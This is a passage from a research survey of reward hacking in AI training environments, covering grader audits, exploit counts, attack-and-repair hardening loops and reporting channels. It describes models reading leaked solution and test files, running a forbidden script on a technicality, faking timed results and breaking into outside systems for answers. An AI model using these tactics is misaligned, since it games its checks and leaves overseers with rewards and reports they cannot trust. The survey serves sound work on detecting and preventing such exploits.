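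*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied the method to 89 realistic programming tasks. It put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded any access. The columns below show how the hacking rate changed as the instructions became more specific.

| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read "admin" |
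|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A developer who does not know where the flaws are can give only the vaguest warning. With that warning, four of the models still hacked in 12 to 25% of tasks, and Gemini's hacking did not decrease. These rates are lower bounds on all hacking because the program detects only exploits of the planted flaws. The rates also depend on the benchmark. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues compared across benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on this one and least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description.

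Both studies need a base environment with few flaws, since an unplanned exploit would go unrecorded. In both, it is also hard to tell whether a model exploited a flaw on purpose. Roth and colleagues describe the note in the "admin" folder as a sign that models should stay out, but its text only explains what the files are for. Claude Opus 5 read a test file in one task, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. GLM-5.2 ran the solution script after being told not to read the folder, reasoning that running a file was not the same as reading it. In the games, a weaker model might trigger a bug by mistake. For a reward audit, intent matters less than whether the grader would reward the exploit, because training reinforces accidental exploits too.

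### From planted flaws to natural ones

The effect of task difficulty seems the most likely to carry over to real training, because it appeared in mathematics, games and programming, and in models ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to frontier models. This is inconvenient for developers, who want tasks that the policy only sometimes solves, because training reinforces an accepted exploit most strongly on those tasks.

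Specific numbers are less likely to transfer. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, but a different learning rate or a longer run could change that threshold. SimHack's predictions carried over from a small model to one about seven times larger, but both were Qwen3 models facing the same loophole. The contrast between Qwen and GPT-OSS suggests that developers should measure the model they are about to train instead of using rates measured on another model family.

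Experiments on small models may also underestimate how quickly a large model would start exploiting a flaw. Lyu and colleagues had to introduce the habit of writing empty answers, whereas the five frontier models opened the leaked files in 23 to 48% of tasks without any encouragement. At those rates, 64 attempts would include about 15 to 30 such hacks before training had reinforced anything. But a folder containing the complete solution is an unusually obvious flaw, and natural flaws in public environments seldom come with hints like those in djinn.

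A forecast is therefore more useful for deciding which known exploits to repair first than for deciding which to leave alone. An exploit with low exposure may become the best one available after the developer repairs the others, so the developer has to measure exposure again after each round of repairs.

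## Surveys of training environments already in use

Several teams have tried to exploit public collections of coding and command-line tasks and counted how many tasks reward a wrong solution. These counts measure flaws that were already there, which experiments with planted flaws cannot do. AI companies keep most of their training environments private, so the counts come from open training sets and from benchmarks, which use similar tasks and graders.

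### Comparing exploits with a reference solution

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) starts with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. Each task has an issue (a written report of the problem), the project's code, a set of tests and a reference solution, which is the patch (set of code changes) that the project's developers adopted.

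The attacker is a language model that reads the issue, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which the prompt labels as the fix it must not write. It then proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the problem, and rates its confidence in each. The benchmark's own grader runs the patches rated at least 7 out of 10.

A patch that passes might be correct, so Rajan first compares its text with that of the reference solution. If the two differ, another model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the ones that the issue describes. The program runs once on each patch and twice on the reference solution, to discard inputs whose results vary by chance. A task counts as hackable if a passing patch gives a different result from the reference solution on any remaining input.

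With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the correct fix. The other 11 were hackable, which is 22.4% of all 49 tasks. The first version of the paper did not compare passing patches with the correct fix and reported 28.6%.

Some exploits detected when a particular test was running and behaved correctly only then. Others handled only the exact names or values in the tests. Two good fixes can treat an unusual input differently, so a different result is not always wrong. A stricter count includes only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

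| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable by the stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

### What moves the rate

All three rows of the table cover the same tasks and tests. The stronger attacker more than doubled the rate, and repeating the attack raised it further. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, and 35 different tasks across the three. The table's figures for this attacker are averages over three runs.

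Hiding the excerpt lowered the rate from 57.8% to 32.0%, partly because the attacker then often wrote the correct fix. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 (31%) matched the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the excerpt. If a bug needs only a small fix, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the right one. The attacker may also have memorised some fixes, since the benchmark has been public since 2024. The 32.0% rate is closer to training conditions because a policy in training does not see the reference solution, but the 57.8% rate reflects more of the gaps in the tests.

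A hackability rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker. It means little unless the auditor also reports which model attacked, what information it had and how many attempts it made. The sample is also small. Rajan took the first tasks in the dataset's order, which come from only two of its 12 projects. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% interval around 22.4% would run from about 13% to 36%.

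### Larger surveys of terminal tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,860 tasks in which a model works at a command line. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) tried to pass each task's grader without doing the work and without access to the grader's code. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks.

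In this survey, passing attempts were classed as hacks or honest solutions by a model judge rather than by comparison with a reference solution. The judge classed 75% of 4,848 passing attempts as hacks and the rest as honest solutions, even though the prompt had told the models to cheat. The team checked the first 49 flagged tasks by hand and found no false alarms. In both surveys, then, at least a quarter of the apparent exploits could be correct work when the attacker had no reference solution to avoid.

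A model judge can miss reward hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* tested models on 517 records of coding attempts. The best model, GPT-5.2, detected 63% of the hacks when it could compare several attempts and 45% when it judged them one at a time.

Two earlier papers give lower counts for what appear to be the same attacks, since all three papers report 3,632 hacks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 331 hackable tasks, including 14 in Terminal Bench 2.0. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323, including 13 in Terminal Bench 2.0. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest collection, but the count for the smaller collections rises from 85 in the earlier paper to 171 in the later one.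 Zeng and colleagues do not explain the rise, and their total exceeds even the 395 candidates that Bercovich and colleagues had before confirming any. The overall share of about a fifth is therefore more dependable than the figure of 47 in 89 for Terminal Bench 2.0.

Bercovich and colleagues also sorted the hacks into classes. One hack can belong to several, and these are the five most common.

| Class of exploit | Share of hacks |
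|---|---|
| A solution that passes the tests but does no real work | 62% |
| Invented output | 29% |
| Following the wording of the task but not its purpose | 23% |
| Reading the grader's code or answers | 15% |
| Replacing programs that the grader relies on | 12% |

The three largest classes do not require any tampering with the grader. Locking its files would therefore leave many of these exploits working.

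### Flaws that expose a whole benchmark

Other flaws lie in the software that runs a benchmark and can make every task exploitable at once. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool for finding them. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map every place where the grader reads something the policy can change. The agent then searches for eight classes of flaw, such as answers stored where the policy can access them, and builds a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

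BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The most common major flaws were letting the policy and the grader share an environment, and trusting output that the policy could alter. BenchJack could hack almost all of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks it attacked. Attackers that could not read the grader's code hacked 14 or 47 of the 89, depending on how hacks were counted.

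A developer can check for one of the eight classes without any attacker. Wang and colleagues recommend running a dummy policy that gives an empty answer to every task. Any task that rewards it has a flaw in its grading logic.

Some newer benchmarks are harder to hack. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack four of them, usually trying each task once without the tests and once with them. An attack counted only if it failed an additional check that the reference solution passed. The attacker hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science. It hacked the three Terminal-Bench tasks only after reading the grader. The SWE-bench Pro V2 figure could be much higher, because on another 35 tasks the grader accepted a patch that the checks could not show to be correct or incorrect.

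### Why higher pass rates do not validate an audit

Checking every exploit takes work, so an auditor might look for indirect confirmation. If lax tests let wrong solutions through, models should pass the flagged tasks more often than others. Rajan tested this with the public results of 134 models and agents on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 of the tasks in its first run, and the 134 models and agents passed these tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than others of the same difficulty. Random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulties produced a gap that large at most once in 2,000 draws.

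However, an attacker can hack a task only if it can get some patch past the tests, and such tasks may also be easier to pass honestly. The attacker got a patch past the tests on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. Flagging all 32, whether or not the passing patches were wrong, gave almost the same gap of 27.1 points. When Rajan also matched the random sets on whether the attacker could pass, they equalled the hackable tasks' gap 9% of the time. Combining three attacker runs gave clearer evidence of a real effect, as random sets then matched the gap only 1.4% of the time.

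Flags can look convincing even when some are wrong. Models scored 14.1 points higher on the 14 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 had passed than on the rest, and 123 of the 134 models showed this pattern. Three of those 14 were false positives, where Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only the correct fix. The agreement between models is weak evidence because they all attempted the same 49 tasks, so if a few flagged tasks happen to be easy, almost every model will do better on them. Randomly chosen sets of tasks showed a gap at least this large 8% of the time, and removing the three false positives cut the original gap to 7.6 points.

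### Wrong solutions in training data

Rajan examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, to find wrong solutions that tests had rewarded. Its developers trained it on 5,016 trajectories (records of a model's attempts), each kept because its patch had passed the tests. The agent learned by imitating these attempts, not by reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which attempts it imitated.

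Of the 873 patches run alongside the reference solutions, 60.7% gave a different result on some input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on an input that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 60 of those 169 as wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. It classified most of the others as harmless, for example because they only changed the order or format of the results. A second model classified 56 of the same 60 as wrong, along with 32 others. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% counting only patches that both models classified as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did.

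The wrong fixes included one that recognised the test's random numbers and returned stored answers, and another that dropped security checks. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did, so a reference solution can be at fault too.

In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the first reviewer judged 26 of 485 patches wrong (5.4%), and the second confirmed 25 of them. In a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the review found 9 of 384 patches wrong (2.3%), with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.4%. Rajan used a stricter review for the third set, so its lower rate does not show that its tests are better. Counting eight more patches that only one of two screening models classified as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%.

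No person labelled any of the cases. Claude models made all of these judgments and wrote the comparison programs, so they may share blind spots.

Results from DeepSWE depend heavily on what counts as a wrong solution. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited attempts that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each attempt, one model lists the task's requirements and writes tests for any requirements the patch may violate. It keeps only tests that the reference solution passes, and a second model discards those that demand something the task did not ask for. By this standard, 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts were wrong, including 7.6% of those on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE.

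Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. But 542 of the 1,344 (about 40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the task. The two audits may have found a similar number of discrepancies but differed in which ones they counted as important, although they examined different models and attempts. Rajan required three model verdicts against a patch, so 0.9% is a lower bound. New tests written for the 12 wrong patches also rejected 19 others that nobody had reviewed.

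It is also unclear how much harm a given share of wrong rewards does. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the verifiers too permissive lowered a model's true ability by 7 points. Rajan cites another experiment, on short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.2 points.

### Damaging correct answers

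Attacks on a grader depend on the attacker's skill, whereas mutation testing damages a correct answer in a known way and checks whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan tried this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A program that used no language model made 780 damaged versions of the reference outputs by scaling values, adding noise, shuffling rows and making similar changes.

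Of the 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output. Four accepted values that were further off than the task's stated precision allowed, and one accepted a table whose main results were missing. The one-shot attacks had not hacked any of the five tasks whose graders accepted wrong outputs. A more persistent attacker, with up to an hour per task, failed to hack any of the 61 tasks it finished, including four of those five.

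Attackers look for shortcuts to the full reward, while mutation reveals loose tolerances and results the grader never reads. Some flaws found by mutation may be hard for a policy to exploit. One grader accepted a map with every value multiplied by 1.34, but a policy would still have to produce most of the map correctly. Such a flaw is more likely to reward careless work than to let a policy skip the task.

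For coding tasks, an auditor can delete one piece of the reference patch and run the tests again. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks still gave full marks after a deletion, while the one-shot attacks on DeepSWE hacked 9 of 112. The true gap may be smaller, because some deleted pieces may not have been necessary. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* applies a similar idea to tasks in simulated apps. Its edits showed that some graders do not detect duplicate entries.

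Auditors can also change the form of a correct answer without changing its meaning, so that any rejection is a grader error. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used this method on four widely used graders of mathematical answers. All four were given the same answer key, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the key's own answers. When a grader rejects correct answers, fewer honest solutions earn reward, so exploits make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts.

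Xin found the opposite error in another grader, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, but never for smaller numbers. This happened because the error it allows grows in proportion to the answer.

### Proving that a task is broken

Sometimes a task's tests contradict its description, so an honest solution fails and only a policy that ignores the description can earn reward. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for such conflicts without running an agent on the task.

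One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third matches the two translations. Lean then checks whether the intended behaviour fails a test. Suppose the description specifies a list in ascending order, but a test requires 3, 2, 1. The formal description gives 1, 2, 3, so any program that follows it fails the test.

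Biyani and Dvijotham tried the method on 349 SWE-bench tasks after deliberately corrupting their tests. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the method proved a conflict in 51.1% of the tasks and wrongly cleared 8.1%. A model judge that only read each task and its tests wrongly cleared 39.8%. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, the method proved eight and reached no conclusion on 12.

Each proof is about the translations, which may not match the original task. In a manual check, 52 of 60 proofs rested on faithful translations. The method also reported conflicts in 6.0% of the uncorrupted tasks. If 20 tasks in 1,000 had a real conflict, the method would flag about 11 of them at GPT-5.6 Sol's overall detection rate of 57%, along with about 59 sound tasks, so only about one in six flags would be correct. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because the original tests have errors too. An OpenAI audit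 that Rajan cites found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that reject correct solutions.

The method cannot detect tests that are merely too weak. In the earlier sorting example, the three test lists agree with the description, so there is no conflict to prove, even though a policy can pass by storing the answers.

### What the audits cost

The costs below include model usage fees but not the computing needed to run the tests. Some are averages per task or attempt.

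| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| One round of attack by Claude Sonnet 4 (Rajan) | $0.03 per task |
| Comparing training patches with the reference solution (Rajan) | $0.05 per patch |
| Searching for a provable conflict (Biyani and Dvijotham) | $0.26 per task |
| Reusing tests across attempts (Yao and colleagues) | $1.38 per passing attempt |
| Auditing every attempt separately (Yao and colleagues) | About $9 per passing attempt |

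The cheaper method from Yao and colleagues audits up to three attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. It found 72.4% of the wrong attempts the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full audit agreed with only about half of the cheaper method's rejections. In the other cases, a test often enforced something the task had left unclear.

Human work costs far more. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, an average of about 33 minutes per task across the full set. The attacks that succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks came after that repair.

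At three cents per attack, attacking 100,000 tasks once each would cost a developer about $3,000. Even $9 per task is less than half a per cent of the roughly $2,400 that Mechanize estimates is spent on computing for each task in training. Model fees are therefore a minor obstacle compared with deciding which discrepancies are real errors. At ten minutes per patch, a person would need about 28 hours to review the 169 disputed patches behind SWE-agent-LM-32B.

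## Trials of attack-and-repair loops, and what more computing buys

When an audit finds an exploit, the developer has to block it without also rejecting honest solutions. People can do this work, but many SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks were still hackable after engineers spent 404 hours on the benchmark. Several teams have therefore used language models for this work. One model attacks a task, another repairs it, and the first then attacks the repaired version.

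### How the loop works

Zeng and colleagues first move the grading out of the policy's reach. In many command-line tasks, the verifier runs in the same workspace as the policy, so the policy can replace the programs that the verifier relies on. They run the reference solution once and use the files it changes to list the task's outputs. From then on, only the listed files go to a fresh sandbox, where the verifier runs.

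The loop then repeats these steps up to 15 times:

1. An attacker reads the verifier's code and gets up to three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task. A judge model confirms that a successful attempt was an exploit.
2. A fixer changes the verifier, the workspace or the list of outputs to block the exploit.
3. A reviewer model rejects the repair if it weakens the checks or changes what the task requires.
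4. The repaired task has to accept a stored collection of honest solutions.
5. A solver that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution has to complete the repaired task honestly.

If a repair fails review, replay or the fresh attempt, the fixer receives the reason and tries again. Each side responds to the other's latest version, as in the double oracle algorithm, but the loop keeps only the newest verifier and never computes an equilibrium. Accepting a repair does not require rerunning the exploit, so an ineffective repair is detected only if a later attack succeeds.

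In one task, the policy has to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Grading ran separately but still copied over the whole project folder, so an attacker could submit its own tests along with its code. The fixer limited the transfer to one file and added new tests. The attacker then disabled the function those tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a replacement, the attacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests. The attacker later made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and the fixer made another repair each time.

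### A weaker model against stronger ones

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to run the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. Three models stronger than Luna then attacked each task three times. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded.

| Type of attempt | Original tasks | Separate grading only | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with no extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
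| Attack with eight published exploit ideas | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separate grading produced over two-thirds of the improvement against attackers with no extra information, but almost none against attackers that could read the code, where the loop produced most of the improvement. The other two attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed a similar pattern. When they could read the code, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 82.4% to 49.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 83.3% to 40.2%. Their honest solve rates stayed within about two points of the original.

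A policy in training usually cannot read the verifier, so the 12.1% figure better matches its situation. But a policy also learns from the rewards for thousands of attempts, which these attackers could not do. Opus 5 hacked 17.6% of the finished tasks at least once without reading the verifier, and about two-thirds of its attacks on those tasks worked. The other tasks may still be exploitable. An attack that works 5% of the time has an 86% chance of failing in all three attempts, but a 96% chance of working at least once in 64.

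### Repeated repair against a single repair

Zeng and colleagues also tried a one-off repair to find out whether repetition matters. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each unchanged task, then gave them all to the fixer at once. Below, "validation" means review, replay and the fresh honest attempt.

| Method | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
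| One repair, validated | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, not validated | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, validated | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repeated repair, not validated | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Repeated repair did better against attacks than one-off repair, with or without validation. It also cost about six times as much in model fees ($1.45 per task against $0.24), and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computing could explain part of the difference. It probably does not explain all of it, because the attack success rate with the code was already down to 76.8% after only two rounds, when the fixer had dealt with at most two exploits per task. The rate was 83.3% for a validated one-off repair based on up to 15 exploits. In the Astropy task, the one-off repair still relied on the comparison function that an attacker could disable, and Opus 5 hacked it in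 all three attempts. All three attempts failed against the version from the loop.

More rounds kept helping, but by less and less. The table shows Opus 5's success rates as the loop went on.

| Rounds completed | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% |

At the pace of the last five rounds, the loop would need about 80 more rounds to stop every attack by a model that can read the code, and the pace was slowing. Against a model that can't read the code, the loop made hardly any progress after round five.

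Extra rounds helped only if the attacker in the loop had enough information. When Zeng and colleagues hid the verifier's code from that attacker, Opus 5's success rate without the code was 26.8% after two rounds and 25.8% after 15. When Opus 5 could see the code, it still succeeded 91.2% of the time. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore give the attacker the code before paying for more rounds.

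The validation steps seem to catch many of the same errors. Removing all of them lowered the honest solve rate to 71.2%. Removing only the replay of stored solutions lowered it to 87.6%, while removing only the review or only the fresh attempt did not lower it. The fresh attempt still caught some errors that replay missed. In a task to write an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after one repair, but a new honest solution failed because it needed a file that the fixer had removed from the list of outputs. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its new checks.

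### Other tasks and other trials

The loop also ran on 53 tasks from KernelBench, where a policy has to write faster code for graphics chips (GPUs), and on 155 automatically generated command-line tasks from SETA. These are Opus 5's results before and after hardening.

| Task set | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
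| SETA | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

On KernelBench, separate grading and timing had already reduced attacks without the code to 3.1%. On SETA, which is closer to the varied tasks developers generate for training, the loop left more exploits and lowered honest solve rates more. Gemini's honest solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

One KernelBench task shows that a task can still be exploitable after the loop stops finding exploits. The policy has to speed up the calculation of an average. One attack gave correct results during the correctness check and zeros during the timed runs, so the fixer made the verifier check every timed result. The attacker then calculated the answer once and reused it, which worked because the inputs never changed. The fixer responded by supplying new inputs for every run. After the next three attacks failed, the loop stopped and labelled the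 task robust. Opus 5 later hacked it by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer did not count it.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate trial with BenchJack, their tool for attacking whole benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. On four benchmarks with better isolation, three rounds brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them. This is weaker evidence than a test with new attackers, because BenchJack was used both to guide the repairs and to evaluate them.

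Wang and colleagues conclude that repairing the code cannot fix a design in which the policy and the grader share a workspace. Zeng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they ran the loop for 15 rounds without first separating the grading, the published exploit ideas still worked in 82.0% of Opus 5's attempts, compared with 5.2% when they separated it.

Hardening is cheap compared with training. Model fees came to $1.65 per task on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the judging and review. At the SETA price, hardening 100,000 tasks would cost about $165,000, less than 0.1% of the $240 million that Mechanize estimates training on them would cost. Tasks that share a grader can also share repairs. In an earlier version of the loop, Zhong and colleagues let fixers on 100 KernelBench tasks copy one another's work. One task's final verifier combined repairs from 13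 other tasks and none of its own.

### Repairs that do not work

In the earlier version, Zhong and colleagues validated KernelBench repairs only against the reference solution, which was too weak a check. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom GPU code, so a repair could block the function and still pass, even though the example in the task instructions used it. The final verifier rejected every attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but it also rejected every honest solution.

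Zhong and colleagues then showed a fixer the failed honest solutions and had it relax the checks. Honest solve rates returned to 98% and 92%, and the attacks still failed. But when they relaxed the verifier from round five in the same way, Gemini's attack success rate rose from 0% to 61%. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the honest solve rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a model made a fresh honest attempt after each repair.

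Rajan provides further evidence that repairs need checking, having had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some of the mistakes were simple, such as a wrong import path or a test that checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

Asking a model whether a repair worked was not a good substitute for running the new tests. In the run without a check against the reference solution, a judge model reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and confirmed only one. Three other runs discarded tests that rejected the reference solution. Even so, 16 of the 42 verdicts Rajan could check in those runs were wrong, because the tests accepted the exploit too. A software error also made these three runs target the wrong versions of most exploits, and Rajan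 noticed it only after running the tests.

Rajan's later pipeline counts a repair only if the new test, when run, accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong patch. By then, a wider search of the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B had raised the number of confirmed wrong patches from 60 to 324. The pipeline produced a working test for 290 of them, or 90%.

That is a large improvement over one task in eight, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier one counted tasks whose tests blocked every known exploit, while the later one required only a test that rejected a single wrong patch. A different wrong patch might still pass. A test that accepts the reference solution might also reject other honest solutions, as happened on KernelBench. The checks used by Rajan and by Zeng and colleagues are complementary, and a developer could combine them by rerunning the exploit, replaying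 several honest solutions and asking for a new exploit.

### The objection from missing information

Even a reliable loop faces the objection that patching must eventually fail, because nobody can specify every unwanted solution in advance. Developers train policies with more computing every year, so people who write patches by hand fall behind. If models write the patches, the defence can grow with the attack, but the fixer still has less information to learn from. A policy can learn what the grader rewards from as many attempts as the developer will pay for, while the fixer must learn what people want from a limited set of examples. People may also never have decided whether some unusual solution is acceptable.

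Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour, and reports that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Some of the trials also support the objection. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, which was to debug a statistical model, the fixer blocked an exploit with extra mathematical checks, but these also rejected solutions that changed the model's objective. Someone has to decide whether such a change is a legitimate way to do the task. Another task required the policy to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The verifier could not distinguish this from an ordinary deletion, so no patch to its code could help.

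But most of the exploits in these trials were clearly cheating. A fixer can tell from the task description, for example, that a program should not return zeros when a timer is running. Finding such exploits was harder, and more computing helped with that. The defender can also have better information than the attacker. Luna could read the verifier, and its repairs stopped most attacks by stronger models that could not read it. The trials therefore suggest that missing information is not yet the main limit on hardening, although attackers' high success rates when they had the code show that many exploits remain. None of the trials trained a policy on the hardened tasks, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

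### Letting models report broken tasks

People who doubt that patching can stop exploits have proposed letting a policy appeal when a task appears broken. If honest work cannot earn the reward, a policy that cannot appeal can earn it only through an exploit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security evaluation in which agents broke into other companies' systems while looking for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than broken, so an appeal would need evidence, such as proof that a required file is missing.

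In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested a similar idea on eight models, using nine coding problems whose graders had known defects. Each model attempted the problems under four conditions: with a tool for reporting a defect, with a written rule against changing tests or storing answers, with both, and with neither.

| Set-up | Attempts with reward hacking |
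|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written rule | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect, so they would also help a developer repair the grader. The models solved about half of the problems with or without the tool and the rule. The instructions said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the wording may account for some of the tool's effect. All the remaining hacks in the combined set-up came from two Gemini models.

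Gomez did not train the models or reward them for reporting. A reward for reporting used in training would need its own incentive audit. One proposal is to give an accepted report 1.1 times the reward for solving the task. Suppose a policy solves a task honestly 10% of the time and false reports carry no penalty. The policy would then earn more reward by filing false reports if the judges accepted more than about 9% of them. So on hard tasks, training could teach the policy to file false reports instead of attempting the task, even if the judges were fairly accurate.

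In another proposal, the policy must state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and it loses reward equal to the square of its error. If the true chance is 20%, the policy loses 0.16 on average by stating 20% and 0.65 by stating 90%. But a policy that never appeals loses nothing, so the developer would also have to plant broken tasks and penalise the policy for not reporting them. The policy might then learn to recognise the planted tasks and report only those, so the proposal also includes checks at random points in ordinary tasks.

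## What training runs revealed that earlier checks had missed

The hardening trials stopped before anyone trained a policy on the repaired tasks, so they could not show what training would reveal. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) documents a full training run at General Reasoning, a company that trains AI agents to work in groups. It reports that the team audited its environments before launch and then had to keep repairing them throughout the run.

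### The Avalon-M1 run

The policy is a 120-billion-parameter model that plays every role in a small organisation of one chief executive and up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and training rewards all of them for the group's result. The run used 147 environments. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories of environment code and also changed the software that the environments share.

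Some flaws came with public training sets. SWE-rebench V2 listed the hidden tests by name whenever a submission failed, R2E-Gym included problems with no description, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K lacked programs they needed.

Every one to three days, the team searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for attempts to read the grader's files, downloads from code-hosting sites, and reference answers in feedback. It also looked for large groups of sessions with identical scores, which often meant that a constant answer was earning reward. For each environment, it reconstructed what the three highest-scoring sessions had produced.

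Zarov and colleagues sort the flaws by cause but do not estimate how many an earlier check could have caught. For each cause, the last column below lists a suggested check that might have caught at least some of the flaws.

| Cause | Repositories | Possible check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers leaked in feedback or error messages | 60 | Submit wrong answers and search the replies |
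| Failures that end a session | 49 | Run many sessions at full load |
| Repeat submissions graded again | 48 | Submit the same answer twice |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 | Grade the reference solution |
| Ungraded input ends the attempt | 24 | Send a message that is not an answer |
| Agents interfere with one another | 24 | Run several agents at once |
| Honest work blocked or results hidden | 23 | Replay varied honest solutions |
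| Constant answers that earn much of the score | 16 | Score trivial policies |
| Work handed to an existing program | 15 | Break each rule on purpose |
| Solutions recoverable from the environment | 14 | Search the files and version history |
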